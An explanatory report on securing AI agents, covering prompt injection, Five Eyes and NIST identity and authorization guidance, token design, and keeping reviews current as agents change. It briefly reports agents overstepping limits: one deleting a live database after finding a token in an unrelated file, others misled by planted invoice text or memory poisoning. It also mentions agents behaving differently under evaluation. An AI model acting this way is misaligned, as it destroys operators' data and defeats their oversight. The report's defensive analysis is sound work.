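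Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write files there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

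Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to state which one it was using. He proposed replacing file names with "capabilities", each of which identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but he would have none for the billing file and so could not direct the compiler to it. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the software security company Semgrep, argues that agents will produce huge numbers of confused deputies and that capabilities are still the right tool for managing them.

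David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which also co-wrote the guidance, doubts that anyone can cure prompt injection in language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he compares it with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the visitor's input as data. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, he argues, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only make an attack less likely or less damaging. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

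David C recommends safeguards outside the model, but a rule he likes would have much the same effect as Hardy's remedy. The rule, which came out of an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While reading an invoice, the procurement agent could then do only what the supplier could do. Suppliers can't edit the contract system, so the agent couldn't act on the planted line even if the line misled it.

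### What is new about agents

The argument for giving agents separate rules usually starts by comparing them with predictive tools. An agent acts on an error, as at the substation where a bad forecast led to two valid entries in the utility's systems. It often inherits authority from a user or another system. Its tasks are open-ended, which makes it hard to list the permissions it will need. The logs show an authorised identity whether the agent is serving its owner or an attacker.

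For decades, organisations have run programs that act on their own. An overnight script can pay thousands of bills through a service account, and a trading algorithm can place orders faster than anyone can read them. Like agents, these programs turn errors into actions, and their logs show an authorised account. Many also run with authority that someone set up for another purpose, a problem Hardy's compiler had in the 1970s. The only clear difference is that agents have more open-ended tasks.

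That difference is real, because an agent picks its next step while it is running. An engineer can read the bill-paying script, list the operations it performs and permit only those. A trading algorithm may buy far more than its owners expected, but it can only place, change and cancel orders. The PocketOS agent had a staging problem to fix, and nobody listing the permissions for that job would have included deleting the live database. A script written for the job wouldn't have searched unrelated files for a token. The NCSC makes a related point in UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*, saying that an agent's behaviour may depend on model outputs that are probabilistic and not fully determined in advance.

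The weakness that David C describes is also new, or at least much worse. Tymshare could change its compiler to separate the two kinds of authority, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably inside a language model.

Both differences are matters of degree. The operator can always set an outer limit on what an agent does by choosing its tools. If the utility's agent had two tools and read only the utility's own forecasts, it would be close to a script. An agent with a web browser, an inbox and the ability to run commands is much less like one, because it can read text written by strangers and has many ways to respond. The case for special treatment is strong for that kind of agent and fairly weak for the narrow kind, though both count as AI agents.

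### Old frameworks and human controls

The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their established cyber security frameworks, because AI systems are IT systems that run on ordinary hardware, software and networks. But they also warn that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for autonomous agents.

These positions are compatible because a framework consists mostly of principles, such as least privilege, layered defences and planning for incidents. Many of the mechanisms, the checks that put those principles into practice, are designed for human users. For example, many government agencies follow "zero trust", an approach that keeps verifying users and devices even when they are inside the network. Larry Kovalsky, a director at the security company Netskope, writes that in practice the repeated checks rely on human signals such as location,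 behaviour and the state of a laptop. An agent logs in once and then works through the session without producing a signal that would trigger another check.

The agencies keep the principle but move the check to each privileged call. They recommend that an agent present fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every such call, and that a central service decide on each request separately. (NIST, the American standards institute, has a separate project on the technical design of such credentials.) The agencies also adapt the separation of duties, which banks often apply by requiring one employee to enter a payment and another to release it. They suggest dividing agents into roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", so that the agent that reads outside material isn't the one that acts on it. This would have made the invoice attack harder, provided the reading agent could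 pass on only a few fixed fields, such as the amount and the invoice number.

Other human controls are harder to replace. A second employee is a useful check on a payment partly because she has her own knowledge and could lose her job for approving a fraud. The agencies recommend having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and a secondary agent check new tasks against policy. But the same planted text might well mislead two agents built on the same model. The agencies also list exploiting "consensus mechanisms" among the things a rogue agent can do, which is a reason to be wary of this advice.

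### Low-risk tasks only

The guidance's firmest advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies also ask organisations to consider whether they need an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping a tedious process may be safer than automating it.

An organisation that goes ahead should expand the agent's access and independence in stages. The utility from the first section might let its agent read forecasts and draft work orders for a few months. If the drafts were good, the agent could start filing them with the outage-approval desk. If they later got worse, the utility would withdraw that permission. Changing the load-transfer settings would stay off limits because a mistake could overload a transformer, so the task is not low-risk. For industrial equipment, the agencies refer readers to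 CISA's separate principles on AI in operational technology.

The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies' examples of such actions are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They want a person to review any request to delete logs. They also recommend making completed actions reversible where possible and keeping earlier versions of the agent so that staff can return to one that behaved well. A human check on deletions would have helped PocketOS, but only if Railway had enforced it.

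Staged deployment depends on good evidence from each stage, but the agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour while under evaluation. Months of good work orders would therefore be weaker evidence if the agent could tell that it was being evaluated. Live monitoring after each expansion of the agent's powers helps, but it can detect problems only once the agent already has those powers.

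Human approval also gets harder as the agent gets faster. The California grid operator's agents process about one outage request a second. Reviewing every result properly would use up much of the time saved, and approving results in batches would be a weak check. The agencies acknowledge that agents can outpace human monitoring. They propose ranking actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility and applying safeguards accordingly, which lets reviewers concentrate on the few actions that could do serious harm.

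Limiting agents to simple work is sound security advice, but it also asks organisations to give up a good part of what they are paying for. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC expects agents to be most useful where tasks are "repetitive, well-understood and low risk". An ordinary script can often do such tasks, and its owner can list its permissions exactly. Organisations buy agents largely for messier work, which is harder to describe in advance and harder to secure.

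It is unclear how many infrastructure operators are following the guidance. The agencies write that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in infrastructure and defence. CISA (2026) used similar words in its bulletin, and its press release, which appears in HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, describes both sectors as "increasingly deploying" agents to support mission-critical systems. Read literally, these statements mean that many of the guidance's intended readers had already gone further than it advises.

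A milder reading is possible, because an agent can do a low-risk job inside a very important system, as the Californian agents seem to. But whether their work is low-risk depends on how carefully human reviewers check it, and a list of planned outages is arguably sensitive. The agencies name no deployments that would settle the matter. They do recommend that high-stakes actions require both human approval and agreement among several agents. That rule would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk tasks, so the agencies presumably expect some organisations to go beyond their advice.

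On 20 August the British agency published further, interim advice on running agents, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency recommends first asking how much autonomy a system needs, and formal guidance is still to come.

### Whether organisations can comply

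Most of the evidence on readiness comes from surveys that security companies paid for. The most detailed is *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), for the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. It collected 228 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, funded the survey and helped write the questions. Several answers can be compared with what the agencies recommended four months later.

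| Recommendation | Closest survey answer |
|---|---|
| Give each agent its own identity | 36% give agents a dedicated identity; 43% use shared service accounts and 31% a human user's identity (respondents could choose several) |
| Use credentials that expire when the job is done | 20% refresh credentials continuously or at every use; 33% don't know how often they do it |
| Limit access to what the agent's task needs | 18% base access on the agent's own permissions; 23% use those of the person making the request |
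| Require human approval for high-impact actions | 53% have approval or review steps |
| Make actions traceable to the agent | 32% can "very clearly" tell agents' actions from people's |

These questions are about what an organisation does, so they are harder to slant than questions about opinions. In Aembit's survey, 74 per cent of respondents also agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary, including 53 per cent who agreed only "somewhat".

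Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), the press release for the survey, puts the best-known result at 68 per cent, but that figure counts everyone who gave any answer short of "very clearly". In the same survey, 69 per cent agreed, at least somewhat, that they could trace an agent's action back to whoever or whatever started it. The data are also slightly inconsistent, since 18 per cent reported using no agents at all but only 15 per cent reported having none in production. Some respondents were probably guessing about parts of their organisation that they don't see.

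Market Connections' *From Policy to Practice* is a survey of 275 IT and security leaders in American federal civilian and defence agencies. It dates from May 2026, the same month as the guidance, so it shows agencies' starting position rather than their response. Netskope, which sells security products to these agencies, sponsored it. Only 11 per cent of respondents had fully brought AI into their zero trust systems, and 13 per cent enforced security policy consistently across AI agents, applications, devices and cloud services. About a quarter reported high or complete visibility into AI activity that runs through APIs, which is how agents usually act. Netskope's *Federal AI Security Playbook* (2026) adds that 28 per cent considered their security tools ready for more AI, while only 9 per cent of those at the Department of War did.

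Kovalsky uses the survey to argue that agencies are not ready for the guidance. He says the guidance makes knowing what an agent can reach "a named federal security requirement", which overstates its legal status. He also writes that few agencies could list on demand everything their agents can reach. This is plausible given the visibility figure, but he cites no direct measurement.

Three other vendors have paid for surveys with similar conclusions, which the Cloud Security Alliance published. Strata, which sells identity software, commissioned *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which found that 18 per cent of more than 285 professionals were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents. Oasis, another identity company, paid for the survey behind *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks via NHI* (2026), which found that 78 per cent of organisations had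 no formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities. Zenity, which sells AI security and governance, funded the survey announced in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026).

Each survey found a shortage of the kind of thing its sponsor sells. The answers could still be accurate, and respondents have their own reasons to make their security sound better than it is. But the surveys' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their funding were independent. They also contain little data specific to water companies, hospitals or power grids.

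A further Cloud Security Alliance survey, from April 2026, is more encouraging about autonomy. It found that 53 per cent of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones, which is close to what the agencies advise. Another 24 per cent kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13 per cent ran agents fully autonomously. When an agent tried to exceed its scope, however, 38 per cent required human approval, 24 per cent required a log entry, and only 11 per cent blocked the action automatically, as strict least privilege would.

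## NIST's project on agent identity and authorization

An organisation that wants to give each agent its own short-lived credential still has to find products that can do it and make them work together. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, is trying to show how. It builds example systems in its laboratories from commercial products and publishes the designs for others to copy, though private companies don't have to use them.

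### From the concept paper to the August post

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. The concept paper consists largely of questions. Some are basic, such as what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that identity should outlast the task. The hardest is how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

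The paper lists five areas of interest. Four are distinguishing agents from people, deciding what each agent may access, linking an agent to the user it works for, and logging its actions under its own name. The fifth is tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, which would have helped against the invoice fraud in the Five Eyes scenario. With a record showing that the new account number came from a supplier's PDF, the payment system could have held the payment for a person to check.

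NIST limited the first phase of the project to agents that an organisation runs itself. It left out external agents from untrusted sources, so the project would not have helped Services Australia keep OpenAI's agent out of its Medicare portal. The three possible use cases are office work, security analysis and software development, none of which involves industrial equipment.

The comment period closed on 2 April. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, told a conference that the centre received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He also said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this kind of work. One early result was a decision to cover consumer uses as well as enterprise ones. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and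 Authorization*, the project's web page, announces a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, separately asked for advice on securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed the responses and found that companies such as Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare wanted agents to have verifiable credentials, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed. It also found a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

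In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post of 27 August, Galluzzo and his colleague Bill Fisher described what the centre had learned so far. The post is mostly about old bad habits. People share their own passwords with agents, which makes it impossible to show later who did what. Developers give agents keys that never change and leave those keys in configuration files and logs. Employees run agents on their laptops under their own accounts, so each agent can do whatever the employee can. The post recommends confining local agents to a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few ways out.

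Fisher and Galluzzo also warn that an agent with strictly limited access may exploit a vulnerability or find an abandoned credential. In April, PocketOS's agent had similarly found a token in an unrelated file. An organisation preparing for agents therefore needs to clean up its old credentials, including those it never meant an agent to use.

### The ten tenets

NIST followed on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out ten tenets. Booth wrote it with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets together rather than one by one, but it makes the main requirements clear.

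Every agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. A utility that ran three agents on one service account would fail this requirement, because its logs could not show which agent had changed a work order. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise.

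The tenets also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it tries to do. The model can propose any action, but a separate program allows or blocks it. That program should be deterministic, meaning that the same request under the same conditions always gets the same result. For example, a rule that compares two account numbers works the same way even if text hidden in an invoice has misled the model. This is NIST's version of the earlier distinction between instructions and permissions. According to Biometric Update, the institute holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

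Finally, the agent's actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident log, which the agent cannot alter and in which any change leaves a trace. One common method is to store with each entry a short code computed from the previous entry, so that the codes no longer match if an entry is edited or removed. The insider in the Five Eyes scenario who got a patching agent to delete firewall logs would have failed if the logs had been of this kind.

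These requirements depend on one another. NIST combines delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic decisions to stop a confused deputy. A unique identity would not have stopped the invoice fraud, because the procurement agent did send the request. Even if the agent needed permission to edit bank details, a fixed rule could require that a named employee had asked for the change, and the delegation record would show whether anyone had.

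Organisations are supposed to apply the tenets according to risk, which leaves them a lot of discretion. A utility could reasonably rate a work-order agent as low-risk, then find that one of its orders had taken a pump out of service when it was needed. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The ten tenets are therefore a target for designers, and a supplier that claims to comply with all of them deserves some scepticism.

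### What the existing protocols contribute

It takes more than one standard to identify an agent, show whom it works for and limit what it does. The concept paper names several, each of which covers part of this.

Workload identity covers the agent itself. A workload is a running piece of software, such as one copy of an agent on one server. SPIFFE is a framework for giving workloads cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is a program that implements it. When the agent starts, SPIRE checks facts about it, such as which program file is running and on which machine, against an entry that an administrator has registered. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate and replaces it before it expires. The agent therefore doesn't need a stored password that someone else could find in a file.

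OpenID Connect lets an identity server confirm to another program which person has logged in. OAuth 2.0, which Drift used to connect to its customers' Salesforce accounts, handles permissions by issuing tokens that grant limited access. OpenID Connect is built on OAuth 2.0, so many organisations use both.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for agents to find and use outside tools and data. It relies on OAuth and OpenID Connect for delegation and authentication. A product that supports MCP can therefore still have a connection with far too much access, depending on how its owner sets up the token.

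| Standard | What it does | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | Identifies the running agent | Whom the agent is working for |
| OpenID Connect | Confirms which person logged in | What the agent may do for that person |
| OAuth 2.0 | Issues tokens with limited permissions | Whether a permitted action is sensible |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Authentication and permissions |
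| Next Generation Access Control | Applies detailed access rules based on attributes of users and objects | Writing good rules |
| Model Context Protocol | Connects agents to tools and data | Authentication and permissions |

Newer additions fill some of the gaps. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) requires the agent to sign each request with a private key, so a copied token is useless without that key. Rich Authorization Requests let a token describe a permission in detail rather than by broad category. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the original permission through a chain of agents and reduce it at each step. AuthZEN gives systems a standard way to request an authorization decision from a separate policy service.

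### A maintenance query at a water utility

In a hypothetical example of how these parts could fit together, an engineer at a water utility wants to know which of the four pumps at the Eastfield station are overdue for inspection. She gives the job to an agent that can read maintenance records and draft work orders.

She logs in at 10.00am, and OpenID Connect confirms who she is. The agent already has a certificate from SPIRE. Its software presents both proofs to the utility's authorization server and asks to read the pump records. The server checks that the engineer is responsible for Eastfield and that the agent may handle maintenance queries, then issues a token with these contents:

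| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| For whom | Engineer 217 | Links each action to the person who asked |
| Who acts | Maintenance agent 4 | Distinguishes the agent from her and from other agents |
| Audience | Maintenance records system | Other systems reject the token |
| Scope | Read pump records, Eastfield only | Rules out changes and other stations |
| Key | Fingerprint of the agent's public key | A thief who copies only the token can't use it |
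| Expiry | 10.10am | The token stops working after ten minutes |

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that when an agent does a task for one person, each request carry both their identities. He says the agent should be able to do only what both are allowed to do. For example, if an engineer can close work orders but the agent can't, the token for her task doesn't cover closing them. The agent may read records for every station in the region when it works for other people, but on her task it can read only the ones she is allowed to read.

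The agent requests the record for Pump 1 and signs the request with its private key. The maintenance system checks the signature and the token's audience and expiry time, then queries the policy service on whether to allow this call. The policy service can consider changes since 10.00, such as the engineer going off shift or an administrator suspending the agent. It allows the call, and the maintenance system repeats the process for the other three pumps. If the agent tried to read a speed setting from the pump control system, that system would refuse because the token names a different audience.

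Pump 3 is five weeks overdue, so the agent proposes taking it out of service on Thursday from 8am to noon. This needs a work order, which is a write action, but the token only allows reading. The authorization server therefore sends the engineer's phone an approval request that lists the pump, date and hours. The server builds this message from the fields of the proposed order, not the model's summary, because a misled model might describe the order wrongly. The message also bypasses the agent, so the agent can't approve its own request.

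She approves at 10.05, and the server issues a second token that lasts two minutes and covers one work order with exactly those details. With this detailed authorization, the system rejects the order if the agent submits Pump 2 instead. An ordinary permission to "write work orders" would have let the agent pick any pump. Thakker also wants separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it, and wants an agent's change to go through the same review as a person's, so the order would still go to the supervisor who checks the engineers' orders.

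At 10.06 the security team finds that someone has broken into the agent's server. They disable the agent's identity, which stops it from getting new tokens, and the policy service starts refusing its calls. The maintenance system checks with that service on every request, so it rejects the agent's next one. If it had checked only the token's signature and expiry time, the agent could have kept reading records until 10.10.

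### Ten minutes against a year

The utility could have used a static key instead and replaced it once a year. A thief who stole that key at a random moment would have six months to use it, on average, compared with five minutes for the ten-minute token. According to NIST, static keys also usually give broad access to a service, with no way to limit an agent to particular operations.

The fraction shows how much longer a stolen key works, but it doesn't measure the reduction in risk. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds, well within the life of a ten-minute token. A short life helps more against a slow theft such as Drift's, which went on for at least ten days, though an intruder may be able to get new tokens. Thakker warns that a refresh token stored beside a short-lived token is "a long-lived secret by another name". An intruder who controls the agent's server could also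 request a new token every ten minutes, 52,560 times in a year if nobody noticed. Tying the token to that server stops him from using a copy elsewhere, but he may be able to do the damage from the server itself.

### Where valid tokens are not enough

Suppose that Pump 2 at Eastfield is already out for repair and only the control room's system shows this. The agent's order would leave the station with two of its four pumps working on Thursday morning. Every token would be valid, and the engineer might approve the order because she had no more information than the agent. The utility could add a rule that three pumps must always be available, but somebody would have to think of it beforehand, and enforcing it would require data from the control room.

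Readers made much the same point in comments on the August post. One wrote that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Another pointed out that after a person has authorized the work, an agent may switch tools, delegate to another agent or find a different route to its goal. Each authorization can be valid while the job as a whole moves away from what the person wanted. Checking every call helps, but a policy service that evaluates one call at a time may not detect a pattern across calls.

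The agent itself can change too. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity industry group, warns of "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change but its authorization doesn't, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. If a supplier replaced the model behind the maintenance agent, the agent could keep its name and permissions. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes tying an agent's short-lived identity to signatures of its current code and model and checking those signatures at each critical operation, so a new model would need a new approval. This could be hard to enforce when the model runs on the supplier's computers, and a correct signature doesn't show that the new version works as well as the old one.

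NIST expects agents that ask for human approval too often to train people to approve requests just to stop the prompts. Attackers who have stolen a password sometimes exploit the same reaction by sending the victim repeated login prompts until he taps "allow". If a water utility had 20 agents that each proposed 30 changes a day, its staff would receive 600 approval requests daily. Reviewing them at half a minute each would take five hours, and few people would read the last hundred carefully. Some AI companies are working on "flight plans", in which a person approves a series of actions in advance. This cuts the number of prompts, but the person has to approve some steps before anyone knows what the agent will find.

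Agents can also ask users for information during a task, a feature that MCP calls elicitation. This is useful when the engineer has named the wrong station, but an agent could also use it to ask for her password, which the protocol warns against.

Older equipment is a more basic obstacle, since many industrial controllers cannot read tokens. For services that accept only static keys, Thakker recommends a proxy, a program between the agent and the service that checks the agent's identity and adds the key to each request, so the agent never receives it. A utility could put a similar gateway in front of a pump controller, provided its network blocked every other route to the controller.

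The proxy then becomes an attractive target because it holds the authority that the agent lacks. A proxy that adds a key to any request it receives is a confused deputy, meaning it can be tricked into misusing its authority. If several agents share one key behind the proxy, the service's logs don't show which agent made a request. If the proxy runs on the agent's own server, the key is still on that server. Thakker wants the proxy to have separate identities for agents, narrow permissions and a list of allowed destinations. The proxy has to enforce these controls because the old equipment can't check anything itself.

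### Adapting old standards or building new ones

Most of the people NIST has heard from want to adapt existing standards. Galluzzo said the community is divided between this evolutionary approach and a revolutionary one, and that more people favour the evolutionary approach. NIST favours it too, and the August post calls today's standards and practices the foundation for future agent protocols. Adapting existing standards has practical advantages, because organisations already run OAuth and engineers have had years to find its weak points. Companies that sell identity products built on these standards also have a commercial reason to prefer this approach.

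The case for something new is strongest when agents work across organisations. A commenter from Hushmesh, which is developing an alternative, argued that an agent inherits the weaknesses of its operator, including the operator's administrators and handling of keys. For example, the water utility's agent might ask a contractor's agent to arrange a crane, and the contractor's agent might book one through a hire company's agent. The hire company can verify the tokens, but it can't see how well the utility protects the keys that signed them. Businesses already accept this kind of uncertainty with ordinary software and manage it partly through contracts, but chains of agents could make it worse, especially if they form without planning.

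Kantara's experience gives the revolutionary camp some support. The group planned to extend its framework for digital identity risks to cover agents, but found that agents were different enough to need their own framework. An agent may exist for seconds or indefinitely, has no fixed location, and is easy to copy. Its identity may also keep working after its owner has shut it down. These are good reasons to assess agents' risks separately, but they don't show that OAuth can't carry agents' permissions. SCIM also already offers a way to remove abandoned identities.

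SpruceID, a digital credentials company, suggested that NIST's demonstration should compare OAuth delegation with credentials that contain the agent's permissions. The second approach resembles the capabilities that Hardy proposed in 1988 and could use formats developed for digital driving licences. A service might be able to verify such a credential without contacting the issuer, which is convenient when different organisations are involved but can make quick revocation harder. Testing both designs on the same task would be more informative than most of the current argument.

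A draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops many internet standards, describes a new hierarchy of registries with an identity document for each agent. Anyone can submit a draft, so submission doesn't mean the IETF supports it.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggested in *IDs for AI Systems* giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about the instance available to anyone who interacts with it. The information could help an investigator work out whom to contact after an incident, or let a user check a safety certification. This would be most useful for agents from outside an organization, which NIST's project initially left out. But an ID scheme can't identify an agent whose operator declines to use it.

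*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth and OpenID Connect with credentials for the agent and for the authority a person has delegated to it. It also proposes translating permissions that a user writes in ordinary language into access rules that others can audit. The engineer might write "look at my pumps but don't change anything", and software would turn this into the read-only scope for Eastfield. A mistake in that translation would produce a valid token with the wrong permissions, so someone would still need to check the resulting rule.

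Standards bodies were still discussing the basics at the end of 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that several groups worked on the problem at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, including the OAuth group, the group for workload identity across systems, and an exploratory session on delegation and tracing agents' actions. She found little of the discussion new and is more interested in why anyone wants to identify agents and what it means for the people behind them. The water utility's log, for example, would also record in detail what the engineer asked and when, and her employer could use that record for purposes other than security.

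### Token guidelines and control overlays

On 15 September NIST (2026) announced final guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. The concept paper had listed them among the guidelines the project would apply, as IR 8587, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*. An assertion is a signed statement from an identity server, such as confirmation that a person has logged in. The FedScoop commentary *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* describes the guidelines as advice for federal agencies and cloud providers on verifying tokens, managing them from issue to expiry, secure design and continuous monitoring. The advice applies to both agents and ordinary software, and is directly relevant to thefts like Drift's.

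NIST's control overlays for agents have moved more slowly. SP 800-53 is its catalogue of security and privacy controls, from which federal agencies choose protections for their systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting some controls, adjusting others and explaining how they apply. In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of AI overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents working together. By March 2026 it had published neither, so agencies deploying agents still had to decide for themselves how, for example, a control on user accounts applied to software that may exist for ten minutes. Overlays could have more effect on government than the tenets, because agencies and their auditors already work from the catalogue.

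The identity project is due to end with a practice guide containing example designs, details of how the centre built them and lessons from its laboratory. FedScoop reports that in September the centre outlined a demonstration in DevSecOps, or software development with security checks at each stage. This is a sensible place to start because coding agents are already common and developers can usually reverse a bad change. The results will probably apply more easily to managing a water utility's maintenance records than to controlling its pumps.

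## Annual reviews and certificates for systems that keep changing

NIST's tenets would make an agent's permissions short-lived, but organisations often rely for much longer on the same evidence that the agent works properly. Suppose an auditor examines the water utility's maintenance agent in January. She checks what it can access, reads its instructions, runs fifty test jobs and signs a report that the utility will use for a year. In March the supplier moves the agent to a newer model, and in May an engineer adds a tool for ordering spare parts. By June the report is still accurate about the January agent, but the utility is using a model and a tool that the auditor didn't test.

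### How an agent changes

A material change is one large enough that earlier evidence about a system's safety or security may no longer hold. An agent can change in at least seven ways, and the utility controls only some of them.

| What changes | Example at the water utility | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier trains the model further on maintenance records | Supplier |
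| Model | The supplier switches to a newer model | Supplier or model provider |
| Instructions | A manager adds a line preferring weekday mornings for repairs | Utility or supplier |
| Tools | The agent gains a function for ordering parts | Utility or supplier |
| Memory | The agent saves a note that inspections of Pump 3 can wait | The agent itself |
| Permissions | An administrator extends its access from Eastfield to every station | Utility |
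| Surroundings | Pump 2 goes out for repair, or a drought raises demand | Often nobody in particular |

The owner of a predictive tool, such as a forecast of water demand, may retrain it every month on new readings. In most agents built on language models, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay the same until the provider releases another version. An agent carries information from one job to the next only because the surrounding program saves notes and adds them to later prompts. A reviewer who asks only whether anyone has retrained the model could therefore miss nearly everything that has changed.

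Replacing the model has the widest effect, because the model determines every step the agent takes. New tools and permissions may not change how the agent handles most jobs, but they increase the damage it can do when it handles one badly. They are easy to find, since an administrator can list them. Instructions probably change more often than the model, tools or permissions, usually by a sentence or two, but one badly worded sentence can affect every work order.

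An agent's memory is hard to review because it can change with every job and nobody approves the entries. Kris Lovejoy (2026), of the IT services company Kyndryl, lists "memory poisoning" among new threats to infrastructure operators. An attacker who gets a false note into an agent's memory may influence its work for weeks. Reviewers can't approve every note, so they have to examine the rules for what the agent may store.

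An agent's surroundings can change while its own files stay the same. Model drift is a fall in a model's accuracy or reliability as conditions move away from those in its training data. For example, a demand forecasting model trained on wet summers will probably do badly in a drought. An agent's instructions can become outdated in a similar way. A rule that Eastfield can always spare one pump is no longer reasonable once another pump breaks.

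### How often providers change their models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, version 4.1 in August, 4.5 in November and 4.6 (the model in the PocketOS incident) in February 2026, or about one release every three months. Developers can usually keep an agent on a dated version after a new release, but the provider eventually switches old versions off. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, when the newer of its two versions would be about a year old. An organisation that delays every change it can may still have to replace the model after a year or so.

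A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had made five major updates to it by the spring of 2025. An update on 25 April 2025 made the model so flattering that it endorsed users' bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. This happened in the consumer product, where users can't choose a dated version, but an agent that checks engineers' work orders would also be less useful if an update made it more likely to agree with the engineers.

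Specifying a model version doesn't prevent every change in behavior. In August and early September 2025, faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models made some of Claude's answers worse. The weights had not changed, so a customer who had stayed on one version could still have received the worse answers.

These cases show that an agent's behaviour can change with or without an update, but not how often the change is harmful. Companies mostly explain the failures that users notice. Many other updates presumably improve an agent's work or barely affect it.

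### How long a review stays current

A simple calculation shows how quickly a review can go out of date. Suppose changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and someone reviews the running version every T years. Just after a review, the reviewed version is certainly the one in use. It is still in use t years later only if no change has arrived, and the probability of that is e^(−λt). Averaging this probability over the interval between reviews gives the share of time for which the reviewed version is running:

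(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

With 12 changes a year and a yearly review, λT is 12 and the agent runs in its reviewed form for about 8 per cent of the year, or 30 days. The first change arrives after about a month on average, and the agent then runs in an unreviewed form for the rest of the year. With monthly reviews, λT is 1 and the share rises to 63 per cent. It is still well below 100 per cent because a change is as likely to come the day after a review as the day before the next one.

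The utility could instead reassess the agent two days after each change. At any moment, the version in use would then have been reviewed unless a change had arrived in the previous two days. The probability of no change in those two days is e^(−12 × 2/365), or about 94 per cent.

Reviewing monthly and reassessing after each change both take about 12 assessments a year, so the improvement from 63 to 94 per cent comes entirely from timing. To reach 94 per cent with fixed dates, the utility would have to review the agent 91 times a year, or about every four days.

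The most doubtful assumption behind all these figures is that every change is material. If only one change in 12 is material, material changes occur at a rate of one a year, and a yearly review covers 63 per cent of the time. Nobody has a reliable figure for this fraction, and it must vary with the job. For example, a new model matters more for an agent that files work orders than for one that summarises them.

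The assumed rate of 12 changes a year could also be too low. Rates for different kinds of change add up, so an agent that has three model replacements, 12 edits to its instructions, five new tools and four changes of permission in a year changes 24 times. If all 24 changes were material, a yearly review would cover only 4 per cent of the time.

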